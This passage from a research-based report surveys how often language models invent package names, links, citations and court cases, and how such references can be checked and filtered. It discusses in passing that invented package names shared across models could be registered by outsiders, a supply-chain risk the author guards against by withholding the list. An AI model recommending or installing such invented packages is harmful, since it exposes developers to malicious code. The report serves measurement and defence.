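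Adding, dropping or changing one character would turn more than half of the shared names (54) into the name of a registered package. These near misses make up 58% of the mentions of shared names. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so many strings are close to a registered name and some of the resemblance may be coincidence. Churilov does not publish the full list because outsiders could register some of the names.

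### Requests for packages that do not exist

Hallucination rates are far higher when the user asks for a nonexistent package by name. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no correct program could satisfy and gave them to 17 open models. Some asked for impossible algorithms, and others asked for packages, header files or language features that do not exist. The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining answers were sensible, such as corrections of misspelled names.

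The rate was 94% for nonexistent npm packages, 87% for Rust and 63% for Python. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted the invented npm package for which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote install instructions and a security tip. At least 16 models accepted the invented package in ten of the twelve npm requests.

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible algorithms. When a request broke a theorem or contradicted itself, models with up to 7 billion parameters hallucinated 84% of the time, compared with 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For requests involving nonexistent npm and Rust packages, the rate fell only from 100% to 85% between the same two groups. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, failed all 22 of these package requests. This fits the contrast between rules, which models can learn, and arbitrary facts, such as which package names exist.

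MiniMax-M3 had the lowest overall failure rate, at 23%, but it still failed half of the npm and Rust requests. When asked about an invented package for cleaning up HTML, it attributed the package to Microsoft, a false detail that could easily persuade a developer not to check whether the package exists.

These rates are not comparable with Churilov's 3.6% to 5.0%, because here the user has already chosen the package and put its name in the prompt. The model only has to copy the name, and it has to contradict the user to answer correctly. In an ordinary request, the model chooses the package itself and can usually pick a famous one.

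The results by type of request support this explanation. Models hallucinated on only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, where the correct name was easy to recognize. Wording also affected the rate, which was 64% for requests phrased as routine work, such as an example for internal documentation, and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. To check that the models that refused weren't just being cautious, Dasu and colleagues included 91 similar requests that could be satisfied. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 such requests.

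Djire and colleagues saw the same effect in smaller models. When they put made-up package names in the prompts, hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points and reached 80.9% to 95.2% in Ruby.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often users ask for packages that do not exist, which neither study measured. To use made-up numbers, if 2% of requests named such a package and the model went along with 90% of them, these requests alone would put an invented package in 1.8% of outputs. That is not far below the total rates Churilov measured. Such requests could be fairly common if people copy package names from one chatbot into another.

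The benchmark is also a limited measurement because it has only 22 npm and Rust requests, which were meant to be convincing, and because another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers. Claude's verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

### Links

The package studies tested what models write from memory, but models that can search the web also hallucinate links. Among the ten models and research agents Rao and colleagues tested, the share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent.

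The two research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. But Google's agent produced almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's had a rate of only 3.5%, so the problem may be particular to Google's system. Rao and colleagues guess that Google's agent blends the addresses of several pages it has found, while OpenAI's may be restricted to pages it visited. They had no access to either system, so they could not check this.

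A larger test covered 168,021 links from three newer models, which answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of links that failed to open, whether hallucinated or stale, was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

These rankings are fragile. When Rao and colleagues used a different link checker on a fifth of the questions, Claude went from worst to best. Its links failed 4.9% of the time, compared with 6.1% for Gemini and 16.0% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is especially hard to measure because 18.2% of its links went to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The larger test counted those links as working after some manual checks. Counting them all as broken would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

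It is doubtful that the hallucination rates reported by Rao and colleagues are lower bounds, as they describe them. A real page that disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved a copy would count as hallucinated, which raises the rate. The rates also exclude references that exist but are wrong, because the study did not test whether working links supported the claims they were attached to.

### Court filings

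There is a count of court cases involving hallucinations in filings, but no rate. Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) described the growth up to mid-December 2025 as an explosion. The numbers have since started to fall, with 462 cases in the database for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

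The decline may be real, but the counts cannot show its cause. Lawyers may be checking citations more carefully after seeing colleagues fined, or judges may have stopped remarking on every fake citation. The latest figures will probably also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

Charlotin's database includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. It also counts false quotations and misrepresented cases, so some entries involve no invented case. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

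Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed British cases, and its total reached 100 in October 2026.

Calculating a rate from any of these counts would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI and how many of those contained an unnoticed fake citation. The 2,334 cases do show that invented citations still get past lawyers, litigants and any checks their software performs.

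### Drawing the same name twice

If invented names occurred at random, independently in each draw, resampling would remove nearly all of them. If 5% of outputs contained one, the filter would reject 50 out of 1,000, and only two or three of those would fail again on the second draw. After a third draw, there would probably be none left.

The repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues suggests a much worse result. Their prompts had all already produced an invented name, as has any prompt that reaches the resampling step. The published shares imply that a single rerun would produce the same name roughly half the time. About 25 of the 50 rejected outputs would then fail again, and about 21 would still fail after ten more draws, because 43% of the names came back every time.

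Even this may be too optimistic, because the test counted only repeats of the original name. When that name never returned, the model may have invented a different one, which a filter would also reject. But the four models tested are now old, and Churilov collected only one output per prompt, which is not enough to tell whether newer models repeat names as often.

Switching models for the second draw should help with names that only one model invents. It will help less with the 104 shared names, which make up 42% of the hallucinated mentions in Churilov's data, and may help very little when the user supplied the name. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, the request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%.

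## How to check that a reference exists

Most of the rates in the previous section depend on a program that checks which names exist, and such programs make mistakes. An existence check extracts a reference from the output, normalizes it (converts it to the registry's format), looks it up, and classifies it as existing, absent or unknown.

### Extracting and normalizing

Extraction means finding each reference and deciding where it starts and ends. Churilov reduces a Python import to its top-level module, so `import requests.adapters` becomes a reference to `requests`, but keeps npm names such as `@ember/service` whole. The extraction skips packages listed in requirements files or installed with newer tools such as uv and poetry. About a fifth of the distinct candidate names it found (696 of 3,445) weren't package names but other text, such as path fragments and template placeholders.

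Citations come in many styles, so *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a language model to split each one into title, authors, venue and year. Checkers that read PDFs also have to cope with damaged text, in which words run together or identifiers lose their endings. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, looked up 5,514 citations from 50 survey papers on AI and classed 939 of them (17.0%) as "phantoms". But İlter blamed text extraction for 737 of the 939, which partly resembled a real record. Another 154 had a DOI that did not resolve, in some cases because extraction had cut it short. Only 48 citations, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. The true rate could be well above 0.9%, since two unrelated titles can also partly resemble each other. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

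Package names are simple to normalize. PyPI ignores case and treats hyphens, underscores and dots alike, so `Scikit_Image` is the same package as `scikit-image`. A check that compared the raw strings would wrongly flag `Scikit_Image` as invented.

A checker that looks up imports on PyPI needs a table matching import names to package names, because no spelling rule turns `cv2` into `opencv-python`. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, had six models write 1,134 Python programs for ordinary tasks. The programs imported only two names that were missing from PyPI, `cv2` and `dateutil`. Both are correct import names for real packages, so without a table every flag would have been wrong. With a table of 15 such names, the hallucination rate fell to zero. The rate would probably be higher on other tasks, because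 these mostly called for well-known libraries.

### Exact lookup for packages and functions

A package lookup should match names exactly because the installer does. `google-protobuf` fails to install no matter how closely it resembles `protobuf`. The check sends the name to the registry's server and reads the status code. In Churilov's scheme, 200 means the package exists, 404 means it doesn't, and anything else, such as a timeout, means unknown.

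Function names can also be looked up exactly, in the library itself, but the check must use the version that the program will run with. NumPy, a library for numerical work, removed the name `numpy.float` in version 1.24, so code that uses it works only with earlier versions. Python can load a library and report whether it defines a given name, but loading a library runs its code, which is unsafe if the model suggested an unfamiliar package.

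### An exact check that was wrong

Even an exact lookup can give wrong results, as it did in the first three versions of Churilov's study. Those versions counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had published. The lists were older than the models' answers, so any package registered in between was wrongly counted as hallucinated. The study also counted import names as package names in these versions.

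For the fourth version, Churilov fixed the rules in advance and checked every name against the live registries with two methods. For PyPI, the methods were its two interfaces. For npm, the second method was an independent database, deps.dev. A name counted as absent only if both methods returned "absent" in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed, the name counted as unknown. The second round guarded against a temporary fault, and the second method against a fault in one interface. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with when the model generated its name.

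For Claude Haiku 4.5, the recheck changed the count of hallucinated mentions as follows:

| | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Flagged in the earlier versions | 1,394 |
| Correct import name of a real package | −189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | −51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | −44 |
| Unknown | −11 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | −1 |
| Still hallucinated | 1,098 |

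The 44 unacceptable names are a judgment call. None of them exist, but many are probably extraction errors, such as names that contain a line break.

Flagged mentions fell by about a fifth overall, by 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4-mini. The difference arose mainly because Sonnet had 169 mentions of unacceptable names and GPT-5.4-mini had seven. A faulty check can therefore inflate the rates and distort comparisons between models.

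The new check can still count a rarer import name as hallucinated, because its table of import names has about 1,157 entries. The table applies only to names that appear solely in import statements. If a model writes `pip install cv2`, the check still treats `cv2` as possibly hallucinated, because the installer will fetch whatever package has exactly that name.

### Approximate matching for citations

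An exact lookup would reject many real papers, because models and people both misquote titles. Citation checkers therefore measure how similar a title is to the closest one in a database. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) counts the single-character edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) that turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

The check accepts a cited title if its similarity to a real title is at least 0.9. This can reject a slightly misquoted famous paper. If a model cites "Attention Is All We Need", turning "We" into "You" takes three edits and the real title has 25 characters, so the similarity is only 0.88. The check can also accept a made-up title with a different meaning. Changing "Bidirectional" to "Unidirectional" in "BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding" takes two edits and gives a title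 of 81 characters, so the similarity is 0.98.

Authors and year provide more evidence. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title overlap + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title overlap is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Attention Is All We Need" shares four of six words with the real title, which gives 40 points. If the authors and year are right, the total is 80, the threshold for a confirmed match, so the citation passes this check even though it fails another. The altered BERT title would also pass, with a score near 90. A perfect title with the wrong authors and year scores only 60, and Naser counts it as hallucinated.

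Naser compares only the authors' last names. This is sensible because, according to *CheckIfExist* (2026), one common alteration is to expand an author's initials into guessed first names.

Checkers also differ in how they treat a bad identifier. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a procedure for teachers who grade dissertations, flags a reference if its DOI doesn't resolve. *MagTrace* (2026) searches for the DOI and the title separately, so a real paper with a wrong DOI still counts as existing. MagTrace's approach is better for checking existence because models often attach a wrong identifier to a real title.

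*MagTrace* looks up titles in Crossref, a large registry of DOIs, and then in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, because Crossref covers older work poorly. It left 41 of the 589 citations it checked undecided, the equivalent of "unknown" for a package, because the closest match was neither similar enough to accept nor different enough to reject.

No bibliographic database is complete, so a missing record is weaker evidence than a 404 from PyPI. İlter could not classify 32.3% of the citations, and notes that many legitimate references in AI papers are to sources the databases don't index, such as code repositories, technical reports and blogs.

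*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, used automatic lookup only to flag suspect references. The lookup found 239 references with no matching title and 225 other suspects, most of which had a real title but inconsistent authors. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and at least one of its details was verifiably false.

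### Why most flags can be wrong

A check with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if invented references are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are invented, and a check catches 98% of them but also flags 2% of the real ones. It catches 49 invented references and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 real ones, so 19 of its 68 flags (28%) are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are invented, the same check catches about 10 and wrongly flags about 20, so about 67% of its flags are wrong.

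In general, if p is the share of references that are invented, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of real references that it flags,

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

In published papers, p can be tiny. *Hallucination Detector* cites a scan by the company GPTZero that found 100 hallucinated citations in 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Assuming 50 references per paper, the same check would find 98 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 4,800 real references.

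Existing tools are far less accurate than that. Badalova and Mayr tested five citation checkers on 104 hand-verified references from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. RefChecker caught the most bad references, 32 of 33, but also flagged 36 real ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, at 20, but missed 15 bad references. If 1% of references were bad, about 98% of RefChecker's flags would be wrong. The test is small and the error rates may not hold for other documents, but a filter that discarded every reference these tools flagged would discard many real ones.

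Checking the flagged references a second time helps a lot if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. In the example with 50 invented references, a second check with the same accuracy would keep 48 of the 49 correct flags and an average of fewer than 0.5 of the 19 false ones. But errors often have a common cause. If two databases both lack an old conference paper, searching the second won't clear the false flag raised by the first.

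### An audit of 69,557 citations

Naser's scoring formula comes from one of the largest audits of citations by language models. Ten models answered questions in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and produced 69,557 citations. The program searched for each citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and kept the highest score. A score of at least 80 counted as a confirmed match, and 65 to 79 as a probable one.

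The headline rates count everything below 80 as hallucinated. They range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the overall rate is 41.7%. Most of the citations behind that figure were close to a real paper:

| Best score | Naser's label | Share of flagged citations |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss, a corrupted version of a real title | 31% |
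| 30–49 | Distant chimera, loosely based on real work | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

If probable matches count as real, the overall rate drops from 41.7% to 17.4%. The gap between the best and worst models also shrinks, from fivefold to about 2.6-fold, and Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth place to last.

To test the thresholds, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations from each of three groups. It judged all 75 confirmed matches to be real, 71 of the 75 probable ones, and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. If those shares hold across the whole audit, about 17% of the citations refer to papers that do not exist. The sample is small and a model did the judging, but the looser threshold seems much more accurate for checking whether a paper exists. The strict one is more useful for finding citations with wrong details.

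Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a citation. Its 27 features include the length of the title, the number of authors and the format of the DOI. Flagged citations tended to list fewer authors, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. The best version was 79% accurate, whereas calling every citation real would have been right 58% of the time. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random hallucinated citation a higher score than a random real one, was 0.876, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

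The classifier's AUC averaged 0.834 on models it had not seen in training, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. Its training labels came from the strict threshold, so it learned to predict failed matches, most of which were probably real papers with flawed details. It isn't accurate enough to replace lookups, but Naser suggests using it to decide which citations to look up first, and estimates that this could cut lookups by 40% to 60%.

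### Agreement between models

Another test that needs no database is to ask several models the same question and keep only the citations they agree on. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Asking a single model the same question three times had a similar effect. Titles that appeared in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, and those that appeared in at least two matched 88.9% of the time.

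According to Naser, this happens because real papers have a fixed source in the training text, while invented ones vary from one generated answer to the next. Two features of the audit may exaggerate the effect. A slightly misquoted title counts as a separate title, so garbled versions of real papers probably end up among the titles that only one model gave and lower that group's match rate. Some prompts also gave every model the same list of real papers to choose from. If the agreement figures include those answers, the prompts produced some of the agreement.

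Agreement between models is much less reliable when they invent the same name for the same reason. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, which would pass any test based on agreement among them. Another 128 invented names came from exactly four of the five models, so a rule that required four models to agree would accept 232 invented names, about a tenth of all the distinct ones. Checking whether a model repeats a name also fails, because Spracklen and colleagues found that a model often invents the same package on every rerun.

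Models can also agree on a name because it was in the prompt. When Hillah and colleagues asked six models for code that used a clustering library called `pyzenith`, all six imported it. The package does exist, but the models' agreement was not evidence of that, because they had all copied the name from the request.

Requiring models to agree also rejects many real papers, since most pairs of models in Naser's audit shared only 15% to 25% of their titles. It may still be worth doing for citations, where databases have gaps. There is little reason to do it for packages, because a lookup takes less computation and is more accurate.

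### Legal citations

Exact lookup partly works for American case citations. In *Plyler v. Doe*, 457 U.S. 202, the numbers give the volume and first page in a published series of decisions and work much like a DOI. But a lawyer can cite the right case and still get the page, the quotation or the legal point wrong.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a benchmark of 1,300 passages to test whether AI systems can catch such errors. They took 1,000 passages from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are summaries that models wrote of what a case decided, and the researchers checked these by hand. The systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The last two columns show the share of each type of error that two of the systems caught.

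| Type of error | What is wrong | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | No case has this citation | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the numbers belong to different cases | 100% | 100% |
| Incorrect page | The cited page does not contain the passage | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the opinion | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresentation | The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 60.3% |

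Looking up each citation is enough to find the nonexistent ones, and comparing the case name with the record finds the mismatches. The other three types of error require reading the opinion. Page errors were the hardest to find because many page numbers are available only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The perfect scores for nonexistent citations may overstate real performance, because the planted citations name nonexistent series of court reports. A model that invents a case is more likely to name a real series with a plausible volume and page.

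GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, caught fewer errors (62.8%) but raised far fewer false alarms, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Both tools would probably have a lower share of correct flags in ordinary filings, because errors are likely rarer there than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of citations contain one. In a separate drafting test in the same study, GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong, counting only nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

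Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test set included 132 correct citations that were missing from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other searches, for example by finding opinions that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. A filter built on a weaker model would often flag real cases as hallucinated because the database lacks them.

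The systems also found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe", a citation that a strict name check would have rejected over one missing letter.

### Probes that read the model's activations

The existence checks so far work on finished text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that reads the model's internal activations during generation and flags names, dates and citations that seem to be fabricated. This work tests whether a trained detector can use the kind of internal signal that Tuomi saw in a few examples.

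To get training data, they had models write long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labeled it as supported or not. They used these labels to train a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns the activations at each token into a probability that the token belongs to an invented detail:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i from a layer near the end of the model. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

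On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model scored 0.90. *Semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. The linear probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the model has already calculated.

An AUC of 0.90 is still too low for a filter. The stronger probe caught about 70% of invented details when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of real ones. If 50 of 1,000 names were invented, it would catch 35 and wrongly flag 95, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model from answering when the score got too high. The answers it still gave were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

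Errors in the labels affect both the training and the test. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The process also labels details with too little evidence as hallucinated, so an obscure but real paper could count as invented.

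Probes are weakest on references that exist but are wrong, because no single name in the text is invented. They also require access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outside developers. A developer can get around this by running the finished text through an open model with its own probe. In tests across five open models, this usually lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04, but it requires an extra run. Probes generally did worse when a larger model had written the text, perhaps because the smaller model reading it recognizes fewer of the names.

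### Calibrated scores for package imports

Most package checkers give a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves no good way to treat a timeout or a package that exists but looks odd. Hillah and colleagues give each import a probability of being a hallucination instead. Each rule in their checker starts with an assumed track record of correct and false flags, expressed as a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate:

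| What the check finds | Assumed record (correct, false) | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not on PyPI, but one character away from a real package | 99, 1 | 0.99 |
| Not on PyPI | 98, 2 | 0.98 |
| PyPI did not respond | 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| On PyPI, but recent and with only one release | 4, 6 | 0.40 |
| On PyPI, but recent and with no named author | 3, 7 | 0.30 |
| On PyPI, but recent and with almost no description | 2.5, 7.5 | 0.25 |

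If several rules apply, the checker uses the highest probability. As people review its flags, it adds the results to each rule's record. Suppose the rule about missing authors produces 20 false alarms in a row. Its record becomes 3 correct and 27 false, so its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The same 20 false alarms would lower the "not on PyPI" rule only from 0.98 to 0.82, because its assumed record is ten times as long.

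A developer can then set different thresholds for different actions, such as blocking an import at 0.90 and sending it to a person at 0.20. These thresholds also cover unknown results, so a timeout, which scores 0.50, would go to a person.

Hillah and colleagues tested the scores on 1,734 programs, 600 of which came from prompts that named obscure or invented libraries. When they used only the rules about missing packages, the stated probability differed from the share of correct flags by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the labels came from the same kind of PyPI lookup as the flags. If the lookup was wrong about a package, the label was probably wrong too.

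The rules for existing packages have even less support, because the researchers set the starting values by their own judgment. These rules added ten flags, all for just two packages, `pyzenith` and `chartcraft`. All ten counted as false alarms in the test because both packages exist, and Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious. The scores of 0.25 to 0.40 are therefore better understood as reasons for a human review than as measured probabilities.

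## Discarding an output and sampling again

When a check rejects a reference, the simplest response is to discard the output and draw another from the same prompt. This is rejection sampling, and two short calculations show what it returns and how long it takes.

Let P(w) be the probability that the model produces the output w, and let Z be the acceptance rate, the total probability of all outputs that pass. The filter returns a valid output w on the first draw with probability P(w). It can also reject the first draw, with probability 1 − Z, and return w on the second, and so on. The total is

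P(w) + (1 − Z)P(w) + (1 − Z)²P(w) + … = P(w)/Z

The filter divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, Z, which is the total probability of the valid outputs. Suppose a model recommends `protobuf` 70% of the time, the wrong package `avro` 10% of the time and the invented `google-protobuf` 20% of the time (these numbers are made up). Z is then 0.8, so the filter raises `protobuf` to 87.5% and `avro` to 12.5%. Users no longer see the invented name, but they get the wrong package more often.

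After a rejection, the filter starts over, so the expected number of draws E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − Z)E. This gives E = 1/Z, which is 1.25 here.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that, of all distributions containing only valid outputs, P(w)/Z is the closest to the model's own by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Fine-tuning the model on valid outputs can't replace the filter, because it never brings the probability of any token to exactly zero, but it can reduce how often the filter rejects an output. Their main theorem implies that a tuned model whose divergence from P(w)/Z is D has an acceptance rate of at least e^(−D). A divergence of 0.5 therefore guarantees a rate of at least 60%, or fewer than 1.7 draws on average. However, the accepted outputs no longer follow the original model's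 distribution exactly.

### How much to discard

The number of references the model has to write depends heavily on how much text the filter discards at a time. In the earlier example of an output with 20 references and a 5% error rate, about 36% of drafts pass, so a filter that discards whole drafts needs 2.8 drafts on average, which contain 56 references. If the filter checks each reference as the model writes it and redraws only the ones that fail, the model writes about 21 (20/0.95). The filter can also check each reference as the model writes it but start the draft over at the first failure.

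This table shows how many references the model has to write, on average, to produce one accepted output. The last column uses 113 links per answer, the average for Google's research agent, and the same 5% error rate.

| What the filter discards | 20 references | 113 references |
|---|---|---|
| The whole output, once complete | 56 | about 37,200 |
| The whole output, at the first failure | 36 | about 6,600 |
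| Only the failed reference | 21 | 119 |

Discarding whole outputs is impractical for long reports. It is practical for short ones, and a system can save time by generating several drafts in parallel and returning the first in the list that passes. With 20 references per draft, a set of five includes at least one valid draft 89% of the time. This takes about as long as generating a single draft but uses five times the compute.

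A filter that resamples only the reference must do so before the model continues, or the next sentence may describe the work the filter removed. Resampling only the reference also keeps the text before it, even if that text caused the hallucination.

Suppose half of a model's drafts open by recommending a popular framework and then give a valid package name 90% of the time. The other half open with an obscure framework and give a valid name only 10% of the time. If the filter discards whole drafts, 90% of the accepted ones recommend the popular framework. If it redraws only the name, the split stays at 50–50, but each draft about the obscure framework needs ten tries on average, and the outputs no longer follow P(w)/Z. Redrawing only the name might suit a user who needs the obscure framework, but it takes more tries and keeps openings that the model usually can't complete correctly.

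The same distortion occurs when the filter acts on single tokens, as in constrained decoding. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a method that draws and rejects individual tokens and estimates Z at each step, so that a later stage can correct the distortion.

### When the same prompts keep failing

The formula 1/Z applies to each prompt separately. Draws from a given prompt are independent, but Z varies between prompts, and a rejection is evidence that the prompt has a low Z. A second try on a rejected prompt is therefore less likely to pass than a first try on a random prompt.

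A few prompts that rarely pass can account for most of the redrawing, even when the average acceptance rate is high. Suppose 999 prompts in 1,000 always pass and the last one passes once in 1,000 draws on average. The average acceptance rate is 99.9%, but the average number of draws per prompt is about two, because the last prompt takes about as many draws as all the others combined.

If a filter rejects 50 outputs and allows up to ten redraws for each, the repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues suggests that it would use about 250 redraws in total. About 21 of the prompts would fail all ten, wasting 210 redraws. About 20 others would pass on the first redraw, and nine might need two each. This estimate is more realistic than one that assumes errors are independent, under which about 53 redraws would be enough for all 50 prompts.

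### Remembering what failed

Part of this waste is avoidable, because plain rejection sampling keeps no record of what it has discarded. If a prompt produces one invented name 95% of the time and a valid name 5% of the time, it takes 20 draws on average to get the valid one. A sampler that excluded the invented name after the first rejection would need 1.95 draws on average.

Adaptive rejection sampling, an older method, does this by recording each invalid beginning it encounters. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) extends it with CARS, a method that gets more information from each draw. The paper's example is a small grammar for sums of the digits 0 and 1, which allows 1+0+1 but not +1 or 0++. The model starts with "0" 45% of the time, "1" 25% of the time, and an invalid token 30% of the time. After "0", it writes "+" 45% of the time and an invalid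 token 55% of the time. After "0+", it writes a second "+" 45% of the time.

1. The model draws 0++. No valid sum begins this way, so the sampler rejects it.
2. Adaptive rejection sampling would now exclude only the prefix 0++. Its probability is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.09.
3. CARS also asks the grammar checker which other tokens would have been invalid at each step along the way. This excludes the invalid first tokens (0.30) and the invalid tokens after "0" (0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25). Together with 0++, it has excluded 0.64 of the total probability after one draw.
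4. CARS stores these prefixes in a tree. For each prefix u it keeps a number p(u), the probability that the model, continuing from u, avoids everything known to be invalid. This is 0 for 0++, 0.55 for 0+, about 0.25 for 0, and 0.36 for the empty prefix at the root.
5. On the next draw, CARS multiplies the model's probability for each token by p(prefix with the token) / p(prefix without it). The chance of starting with "0" becomes 0.45 × 0.25 / 0.36, or about 31%. The chance of starting with "1" becomes 0.25 × 1 / 0.36, or about 69%.

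Removing only the invalid first tokens would have given "0" a 64% chance, which is too high because most outputs that start with "0" become invalid at a later step. CARS corrects for this by subtracting the probability of the later failures from every prefix that leads to them. The 69% for "1" is provisional because the sampler has not yet explored what comes after "1".

Sampling stays exact because the corrections cancel. When the sampler multiplies the adjusted probabilities along a whole output w, each p except p(root) appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, leaving P(w)/p(root). This makes every valid output more probable by the same factor, 2.8 in this example. The sampler still rejects any invalid outputs that the tree doesn't exclude, so the accepted ones follow P(w)/Z, as in plain rejection sampling.

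Parys and colleagues counted how many samples each method needed with Llama-3.1-8B. The files were inputs for testing software, and the prompts for them did not include the grammar.

| Task | Plain | Adaptive | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid XML files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 valid JSON files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 130 |
| 100 valid molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| One valid database query | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

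In some of the file tests, adaptive sampling still rejected more than 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples, whereas CARS rejected between 70% and 95% after 100. On the database queries, all three methods gave the right result between 57% and 58% of the time, as the theory predicts, because they sample the same distribution. CARS needs fewer draws to produce a valid output, but that output is no more likely to be right.

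Rejection sampling also has trouble with outputs the model almost never produces. The researchers first tried requiring a particular timeout setting in every SQL test file. Plain rejection sampling accepted none of 2,000 draws and CARS accepted fewer than 0.1%, so they switched to an easier requirement. Even then, with the grammar in the prompt, CARS ran out of draws for two of three models. For one of those two, a simpler version that excludes only invalid first tokens succeeded, which is odd because CARS excludes those tokens and others.

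For hallucinated references, the main limitation of CARS is the length of the text before the error, because an excluded prefix includes all of that text. If a model invents a package 200 words into an answer, the next draft will probably word those 200 words differently, and the tree will contain no exclusion for the new version. Parys and colleagues describe this as the main way CARS fails. CARS should work well for an install command or a tool call, where the name comes early, and poorly for a report with citations. The tree typically takes up about 430 megabytes of memory, but it took up 285 gigabytes in one run.

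### Rejecting one sentence at a time

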